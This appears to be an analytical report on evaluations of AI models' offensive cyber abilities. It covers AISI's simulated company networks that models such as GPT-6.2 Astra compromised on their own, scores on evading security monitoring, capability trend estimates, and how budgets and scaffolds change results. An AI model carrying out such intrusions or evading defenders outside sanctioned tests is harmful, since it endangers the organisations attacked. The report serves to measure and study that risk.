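The newer checkpoint also improved on Cooling Tower, so the evidence that it is better is stronger than the scores on The Last Ones alone suggest. If the first checkpoint made ten attempts there too, the two ranges together give a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

OpenAI runs its own cyber ranges, but its pass@16 scoring, which counts a range as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, makes it hard to see improvements in reliability. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would pass a range 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.7^16), so it would almost always get the same score as a model that never fails. A model that succeeds on only 10% of attempts would still pass 81% of the time.

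### Zero Energy

In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Its hardest range to date, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped to review the design.

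*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy's defences. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software protects individual computers automatically. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contains no planted attack route. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems and no internet access. AISI gave it only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

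GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The table sets the two Astra results beside the earlier completions, with intervals by Wilson's method.

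| Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
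| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

A dozen runs are enough to distinguish two models when one always succeeds and the other always fails. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra had made 12, the probability that all three failures would be Sol's by chance would be 1 in 455. Both Astra models are clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at this task in this setup.

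The two Astra models can't be distinguished by success rate, but they might be by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin led with GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That was nearly three times as fast as the model's median run, so run times evidently vary a good deal. With so much variation and so few runs, the size of the gap between the two models' medians is only approximate.

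Some news reports compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares passing a test with building one. A fair comparison would need human attackers to try the same network.

OpenAI's best models saturated Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say precisely how much harder, so the two results cannot be used to calculate a rate of progress. They also cannot be used to rank the companies, because AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it plans to test other developers' models.

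### Original research

AISI reports that both Astra models did their own security research on Zero Energy. They formed hypotheses about how the network's services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any earlier range, and takes it as a sign that the models have become better at solving problems by themselves.

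The test may be part of the explanation, however. The Last Ones has a weak route built in, and a model that finds it has little reason to do original research. Earlier models may therefore have been more capable of original research than they had occasion to show. But they were probably not capable enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same open problem as the Astra models and never solved it.

### The missing defenders

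The most serious objection to all of AISI's results is that no security team responds when an intruder sets off an alarm. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and do not penalise the model for actions that would trigger an alert. Zero Energy's security software can block some actions automatically, but no human or AI team watched the network or responded to the attack.

This matters more because the attacks were slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted over 15 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted almost two days. In that time, a security team might have noticed the attack and cut off the compromised machines or changed the passwords, or it might have noticed nothing, as happens in real intrusions. AISI's test cannot show which is more likely, how long a model could keep its access, or how much damage it could do on a live network.

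Irregular's tests give a reason to take the objection seriously. They include tasks in evasion, which means avoiding detection by security controls and monitoring systems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53% on evasion, GPT-5.6 Sol 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Over the same series of models, success on CyScenarioBench rose from 0% to 59%. So the models show no sign of progress in the skill that a monitored network would test most directly. The evidence is thin, because GPT-6 Astra faced only 22 tasks in the three domains combined, and the earlier models may not have faced an identical set. CyScenarioBench itself also includes monitoring tools that react to the intruder, and GPT-6 Astra still succeeded in most of its attempts.

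Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports a large drop in attackers' success rate, to between 0% and 55%, when an automated defender closed network connections and changed security rules during the attack. Alias Robotics develops software of this kind, and the article promotes it. Even if these figures are accurate, the upper one is not reassuring, because an attacker who succeeds 55% of the time has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

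In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has only the detection software. A range with an AI defender would take longer to saturate, because better models would strengthen the defence as well as the attack.

### An accidental head start

AISI also made a mistake in setting up Zero Energy. According to Zorz, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the company's outward-facing machines. AISI says the models in effect began from assumed compromise, as if an earlier attacker had already gained a foothold. Although AISI intended a harder start, Zero Energy therefore shares a limit with The Last Ones, where the model also begins inside the network. The results are much weaker evidence about breaking into a network than about moving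 through it and taking control.

The mistake matters less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. In the next version, AISI plans to test runs that start outside the network separately from runs that start with a foothold inside it.

Other simplifications made the attack easier. AISI turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well on the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A model also succeeded once it had recovered one administrator's credential, whereas a real intruder would still have to find and remove the valuable data.

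The Zero Energy network is small, which might make it easier to attack than a typical company's network in some respects and harder in others. It is simpler to explore but has fewer places to attack, with no real users to deceive, no forgotten old machines and no cloud services. AISI calls the lack of cloud services unusual, because most organisations now rely on them to manage logins.

Finally, AISI ran the models without their safeguards, but Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on higher-risk security work. Approved security professionals can get a version that refuses less, though OpenAI still monitors its use.

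### A floor, but for what?

AISI replies that the Zero Energy result is "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no human to steer them, and better scaffolding or a larger budget could have improved their performance. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its token limit. AISI did not measure how much either Astra model could help a human attacker, who might provide what the model lacks.

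This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AISI has overstated what the models can do under the test's conditions. More effort at elicitation would probably make the attacks faster or cheaper, and might allow GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed as well. But it does not answer the objection about missing defenders, because the success rate on a watched network could be much lower than on Zero Energy, however well the tester elicits the model's abilities. The perfect scores set a minimum only for the models' skill at attacking unwatched networks.

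### What the range adds to the "Critical" rating

Most of the evidence OpenAI gave in September for rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical" concerned the first of the rating's two alternative conditions, which covers zero-day flaws in real systems. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, though OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. It had also found and exploited new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's announcement did not mention any attack on a network.

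Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition, which is carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish with only a general goal. AISI considers the results to show this ability. The evidence is strongest that the attack was new, because AISI had planted no route and the models had to work out their own. The models also received no guidance beyond their objective, although "take control of this part of the network" is more specific than a goal such as stealing the company's research.

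The evidence that models can complete an attack "from start to finish" is weaker, because the accidental head start let them skip much of the break-in. It is also debatable whether Zero Energy was a hardened target. Its design followed many standard defensive practices, and experts reviewed it, but one protection was off, the latest updates were missing and nobody was monitoring the network. If a hardened network must include people who respond to alarms, AISI has not yet tested the second condition.

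Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets does not directly contradict AISI's conclusion. Irregular's assessment included individual software and hardware products and covered only the older Astra model. An attacker can compromise a network even if every product in it is secure, by exploiting how its parts fit together. For the same reason, success on Zero Energy is not evidence that either Astra model meets the first condition, which depends on what the models can do to many real products, and a single simulated company is a poor substitute for those.

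## How fast is measured ability rising?

AISI's range results show that the best models improved between April and December 2026, but not how fast. To calculate a rate, evaluators have to put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. One published method is to measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it. Another is to infer a test's difficulty from the models' scores, since a test that good models fail must be hard.

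### From expert hours to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR designed it for software engineering, and Peters (2025), a software engineer, applied the method to offensive security as a hobby project.

Evaluators start by timing experts on a set of tasks, or by estimating how long experts would need. They then run a model on all the tasks and plot its success against task length. Models tend to do well on tasks of a few minutes and badly on tasks of many hours, and evaluators fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the decline in between. The curve comes from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate how able a student is and how hard each question is. METR's key idea, as Peters explains, was to use human time as the measure of difficulty. If *H* is the model's 50%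 horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × log₂(*H* / *t*))).

The base-2 logarithm is the number of times *t* has to double to reach *H*, and the slope *s* measures how steeply success falls with each doubling. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives one half.

An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the formula gives those odds when *s* × log₂(*H* / *t*) equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. With a slope of 0.7, log₂(*H* / *t*) must be 1.98, so the task must be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours.

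A slope of 0.7 is realistic. The LessWrong discussion of *How far behind are open models* cites METR's time horizons for Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, as 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them implies a slope of 0.71. With the same slope, an eight-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to about five minutes at 99%, though a curve fitted mostly to middling success rates is unreliable at such extremes.

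*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, points out that a horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work unattended. The agent may finish much sooner than a person would. A horizon also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as those tasks resemble AISI's own and the model may use 2.5 million tokens on each.

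To estimate the trend, evaluators calculate the horizon of each model that was among the best at its release, plot the logarithm of the horizon against the release date, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

### How quickly horizons have doubled

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for security tasks was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) came out. Doubling every 8 months means growth of 2.8-fold in one year and 8-fold in two, compared with 5.9-fold and 34-fold for doubling every 4.7 months.

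Both estimates soon proved too low. On the faster trend, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to about 40 by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its day at security, so the frontier was somewhat higher. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them. AISI could not tell whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

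Lyptus Research made a separate estimate with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus used 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The study's best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a two-million-token budget, and a larger budget lengthened it considerably.

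The table compares these estimates with those for software engineering. AISI calculated the more recent software figure from METR's results. That figure excludes Mythos Preview, and including it would shorten the doubling time to 4 months.

| Source | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Security | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | not stated | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
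| AISI, February 2026 | Security | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Security | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Security | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR | Software | to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, calculated by AISI | Software | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The three estimates that start in 2024 range from 4.2 to 5.7 months, which is close agreement given that the tasks and experts differed. Lyptus's two figures come from the same study, so they show how much the estimate depends on the starting date. If progress has sped up, a line fitted to all the years since 2019 understates the current pace because it averages in the slower early period.

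The doubling times are much easier to compare than the horizons. In mid-2025 Peters put the best model's 50% horizon at six minutes. That model, OpenAI's o4-mini, came out about ten months before the models for which Lyptus found a horizon of three hours. Joining the two figures into a single trend would give thirtyfold growth in ten months, or a doubling every two months, far faster than either study found. Much of the gap between the two horizons probably comes from differences in the tests. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 uses of its tools, and had to estimate most of the human times with help from AI. He found security horizons about a tenth as long as METR's for software, and suspected that differences in measurement were part of the reason.

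### How solid are the doubling times?

Errors in the human times distort the trend when they differ between short and long tasks. If evaluators overestimate only the long tasks, the newest models get inflated horizons and progress looks faster than it is. If every estimate is twice the true time, every model's horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same.

AISI's data are weakest for the longest tasks. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few human timings for the six longest. Experts' estimates can change a good deal, as when AISI raised its figure for The Last Ones from 14 hours to 20. That change is about half a doubling, which equals almost two and a half months of progress if ability doubles every 4.7 months.

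Timings from public competitions have a different flaw. For the hardest puzzles, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each one in the contest. That team is faster than a typical expert and may split the work, so the puzzle seems shorter than it would be for one ordinary professional. This may be one reason the time horizons he measured were so low. When he and Jack Payne set out to extend the study, Peters listed its other weaknesses, including that all the longer tasks were competition puzzles. They planned to add flaws from real software, run each model three to five times per task, and pay a security expert for time estimates.

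Six long tasks is also a small sample. Suppose a model reliably solves 80% of the security tasks that take an expert about a day and fails the other 20% every time. It would have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of solving all six in a random sample. So Mythos Preview's perfect score on those tasks alone does not prove that its 80% horizon is longer than eight hours. Its results on shorter tasks make that more likely, but they don't show how much longer the horizon is. To locate a horizon, evaluators need tasks that the model sometimes fails. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so a model that solves every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

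AISI keeps its token budget low, at 2.5 million tokens, partly to delay this problem. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons. METR's trend has a similar limitation. According to *The Customer Is the Builder*, the rule for fitting it excludes any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. That is sensible because measurements above that point are unreliable, but the fit therefore omits the strongest models and would not show whether progress sped up or slowed down among them.

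Finally, each trend depends on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model is responsible for the February result. But this check uses the same tasks and human times, so it cannot detect errors in either, and the true uncertainty is wider than this range.

These problems affect the exact rate more than the direction. A measured doubling time of 4.7 months would be consistent with no progress only if the human times for long tasks were wrong by a factor of about six for each year of the trend. A smaller error that made the true doubling time six or seven months is much more plausible.

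### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's method needs no human times. Ho and colleagues set it out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), and it uses the same logistic curve. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(−α*_b_* × (*C_m* − *D_b*))),

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α*_b_* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. Not every model has to take every test, as long as the tests overlap. If model A beats model B on an easy benchmark, and model C beats A on a hard one, the fit can place all three on the same scale.

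The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 points to both would change nothing. The numbers therefore have no meaning on their own, and Epoch AI calls an index value "an abstract number". On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 160 scores 50%, a model at 165 scores 73%, and a model at 171 scores 90%. Another five points of capability raise that last score only to 96%. The index can therefore account for saturation by treating a small gain near the top of a test as a sign of a large gain in capability. But a few faulty tasks can also shift the result a great deal near the top, so the index needs new and harder tests.

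Epoch AI fitted a version of the index, the Cyber-ECI, to the roughly fifteen security benchmarks mentioned earlier, and drew a straight line through the best models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The Mythos Preview result is for the version that Anthropic's partners received, not the weaker internal checkpoint.

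The overlap between the two intervals is weak evidence that the models are equally good. Both intervals include uncertainty about the line, and an error in the line would shift both models' estimates in the same direction. Direct comparisons are more informative, and Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. Its 100% score on SCONE-bench covers only 12 contracts, but the index also leaves out Mythos Preview's successes on Cooling Tower, because AISI did not publish the average step count that Epoch AI needed. ExploitGym's maximum achievable score is uncertain, but this matters little because Epoch AI got similar results with any maximum of 50% or more. The data therefore have errors in both directions, and quoting the seven-month estimate without its interval would be a mistake.

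A deeper limitation is that the index gives each model a single number, which can't show how its ability varies between tasks. GPT-5.5, for example, exploited more flaws in the Linux kernel than Mythos Preview, although it was worse overall. The benchmarks also mostly measure exploitation, so the Cyber-ECI is best read as an index of skill at exploiting flaws. A model's score might hardly rise even if it became much better at finding or repairing them.

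### Has progress slowed since the spring?

If Mythos Preview had been an isolated jump, other models would have taken until about November 2026 to reach its level, by Epoch AI's central estimate. They got there sooner. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Cyber-ECI scores from October:

| Model | Released | Cyber-ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
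| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 171 |

The best score rose by six points in about five months, twice the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. This suggests that the old trend underestimated the rate of progress, although Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Two models from competing companies reached the same score, which makes it less likely that the rise resulted only from how one company ran its tests.

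Results on AISI's newer ranges support the same conclusion. Its horizon tasks were already too easy for the best models in the spring, so they are of little use for measuring progress since then. But AISI describes the success of both Astra models on Zero Energy as evidence of "a rapid advance" since April.

Epoch AI's general index, which covers many kinds of work besides security, shows no slowdown either. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, above the level projected from the trend before GPT-6 Astra.

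The only flat results are the earlier ones on narrower skills, from Anthropic's discovery test and Irregular's evasion tasks. The Cyber-ECI cannot show whether progress in these skills has really slowed, because it is built mostly from exploit benchmarks and such a slowdown would barely affect it.

### How far behind are models that anyone can download?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. The best closed models, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, are available only through their developers. The best open-weight models are less capable, and evaluators measure their lag by how long ago closed models were at the same level.

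The lag of open models behind closed ones is a useful second measure of pace because it does not require data on how long the tasks take people. An evaluator only has to find an older closed model that does as well as the open model on the same tasks. The lag shows how soon a new ability spreads, and a steady lag means that open models are improving about as fast as closed ones. It does not directly measure how fast the frontier moves, since a steady lag of six months is compatible with fast or slow progress.

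In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The best open model in the test was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short security tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in security skills.

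On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. It matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or could not sustain a plan for that long. Because AISI has few ranges, it treats this result as weaker evidence than the results from short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so its results probably understate their ability slightly.

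Three months later, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI reported a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open model in their analysis was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release. Its Cyber-ECI score of 160 was between those of GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April).

The two estimates differ partly because AISI compares the release dates of the two models, while Mantell and Stewart count back from October. GLM-5.3 was out by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of it, so its lag would be at least a month shorter by AISI's method. That gives five to six months, well within AISI's range.

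The tests also differ. AISI's lower figure of four months comes from short tasks, while the Cyber-ECI includes the exploit benchmarks on which the spring's closed models made their biggest gains. AISI's comparison did not cover those gains, because GLM-5.2 matched models from February, before the gains were made. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

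The lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows. When the best closed model suddenly improves, the gap in ability widens immediately, but the lag in months stays the same because closed models were at the old level until the day before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a likely example from its general index. In May 2026, open models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, closed models would need about seven months to gain eight points, so they had apparently been improving faster than usual. AISI's finding of a narrower lag is therefore not evidence that open models were closer in ability to the best closed ones.

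Percentages can also overstate how far one model lags behind another. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% in July, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Scores can rise by that much in a few months, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean a lag of years. In ExploitGym, the number of flaws exploited rose from 15 for Opus 4.6 in February to 157 for Mythos Preview in April. The lag also depends on the best open model, and Kimi K3 may not have been the best at security.

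Estimates of open models' lag also vary for other kinds of work. Epoch AI's general index put it at three months in October 2025. But *How far behind are open models* reports in its discussion that METR's time horizon for Kimi K2 was level with that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about nine months older. Longer software tasks may be harder for open models than the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, just as The Last Ones was harder for GLM-5.2 than AISI's short tasks.

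When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar security skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within weeks, GPT-5.5 cast doubt on this forecast by doing almost as well as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and better on a range of CTF tasks. The exploit benchmarks later showed a clear difference between the two models, so GPT-5.5 alone did not refute the forecast. GPT-6 Astra refuted it by passing Mythos Preview on the Cyber-ECI about five months after the announcement.

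Open models have moved almost as quickly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and argues for restricting such models. Their finding also concerns what GLM-5.3 can do, not how often it succeeds, and the model still scores five points below Mythos Preview on the Cyber-ECI.

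The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the results for one new range, a small company network called Doing Life. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. With so few attempts, either model could be well ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 did not.

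Neither model completed Zero Energy, which the September model GPT-6 Astra had solved in every full attempt. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should be able to solve it between January and April 2027. Britain's NCSC is less specific, but it also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

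## How much does a score depend on the setup around the model?

AISI and Lyptus Research kept token budgets small when they estimated models' time horizons, which would have been longer with more tokens. The number of attempts, the scaffold, the prompts and the safeguards also change scores, sometimes by more than the difference in score between a model and its successor.

### Token budget

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its security score by much, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private security tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Attempts this long exceed the amount of text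 a model can take in at once, so both scaffolds condensed the earlier parts as they went.

Older and newer models both did better with a larger token budget, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard. AISI cannot exactly separate the models' contribution to the gain from the scaffold's, but it used the same type of scaffold for all of them, so the difference between older and newer models probably comes from the models.

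AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a model's success rate is *S*₀ with *T*₀ tokens, its rate with *T* tokens is

*S*₀ + *g* × log₂(*T* / *T*₀),

where *g* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or log₂(25) = 4.64 doublings, so

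*g* = (30 − 5) / 4.64 = 5.4 percentage points.

At this rate, another ten points would take 3.6 times as many tokens, and twenty would take 13 times as many. The line has to flatten at some point, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models' results on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks and found that all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two were Sonnet 4.5, which had apparently got as far as it could, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which had little of the attack left to complete.

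A larger token budget may not raise a model's score much, even if the model often runs out of tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, yet a much larger budget hardly raised its score. Extra time can raise a score by helping a model finish its work. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of breaking cryptographic schemes, Mythos 5 succeeded on 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks with two hours per task and 47 with sixteen. It used the extra hours to build and run attacks and showed no new ability in cryptanalysis.

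### Ten months of progress from a bigger budget?

A larger token budget can also lengthen a time horizon considerably. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus raised the budget from two million to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.76 doublings, equal to ten months of progress on Lyptus's own trend of one doubling every 5.7 months.

The change in budget may not explain all of the improvement. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model therefore kept its earlier successes and got a second attempt at the rest, which would help its score even if the budget had stayed the same.

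By a rough calculation, the second attempt alone could have raised the horizon to about 7.4 hours. A model with a 29% chance of success on each of two independent attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. If success falls with task length at a slope of 0.7, as METR's figures for Kimi K2 imply, a model has that 29% chance on tasks about 2.4 times as long as its 50% horizon. The real effect was probably much smaller, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again in the same way, but the rise to 10.5 hours is still best read as the joint effect of more tokens and a second attempt.

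### Limits in dollars

Some testers limit spending instead of tokens, which favours models with cheap tokens. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave models the source code of real programs with no hint about any flaw. To succeed, a model had to find a flaw, produce an input that triggered it, and repair the program without breaking its existing functions. The table shows success rates on 615 tasks, each with a 90-minute limit.

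| Model | $1 limit per task | $5 limit | $10 limit | No spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% | not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 14.5% | 20.7% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 17.4% | 22.6% | not run |

Opus 4.5, the most expensive of the four per token, came last with a $1 limit. When Shi and colleagues removed the limit for Opus alone, it had the highest score in the table, but two of the other models were still improving at $10. The same problem affects a later comparison on 920 tasks. With a $10 limit, Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 65.9%. Without the limit, Opus 4.6 scored 62.6%, so most of the gap was due to its price. GPT-5.4 might have improved without a limit too.

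How much extra spending raises a score also varies by model and task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) recorded complete attempts at Cybench and calculated what each model would have scored if it had stopped after spending $0.80. Spending beyond $0.80 raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, because GPT-5.5 had already solved over 90% of the tasks at that point.

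Kassianik and colleagues also tested defence, with tasks in which an agent investigates a recorded attack by searching system logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score on these tasks from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that defensive work depends more on disciplined searching than on budget. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points from spending more than $0.80 on the defensive tasks, more than it gained on Cybench.

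### Second chances

Testers can let a model submit several answers within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues did this on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first answer alone. The smallest gain was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the largest was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines.

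On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and the user would still have to work out which one.

Feedback also helps between attempts. Shi and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, along with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. This raised the model's overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%, and Sonnet 4.5's rose from 10.6% to 15.4% with the same help. An attacker on a real network can usually tell whether something worked, but doesn't get an explanation of what went wrong.

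### Scaffolds

In security tests, changing the scaffold can nearly double a score. With a $10 limit on CyberGym-E2E, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, and on 5.4% in OpenHands, another scaffold. Shi and colleagues found that OpenHands tended to read entire files where Claude Code searched for the relevant lines, so it used up its budget sooner. Part of the gap therefore came from the spending limit, and a higher limit might have narrowed it.

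*APT-Agent* (2026) describes a scaffold for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The complete scaffold succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 54% when two of its components were removed. This shows that the components matter in a scaffold designed around them, but not that a good, simple scaffold would do as badly as one with parts missing.

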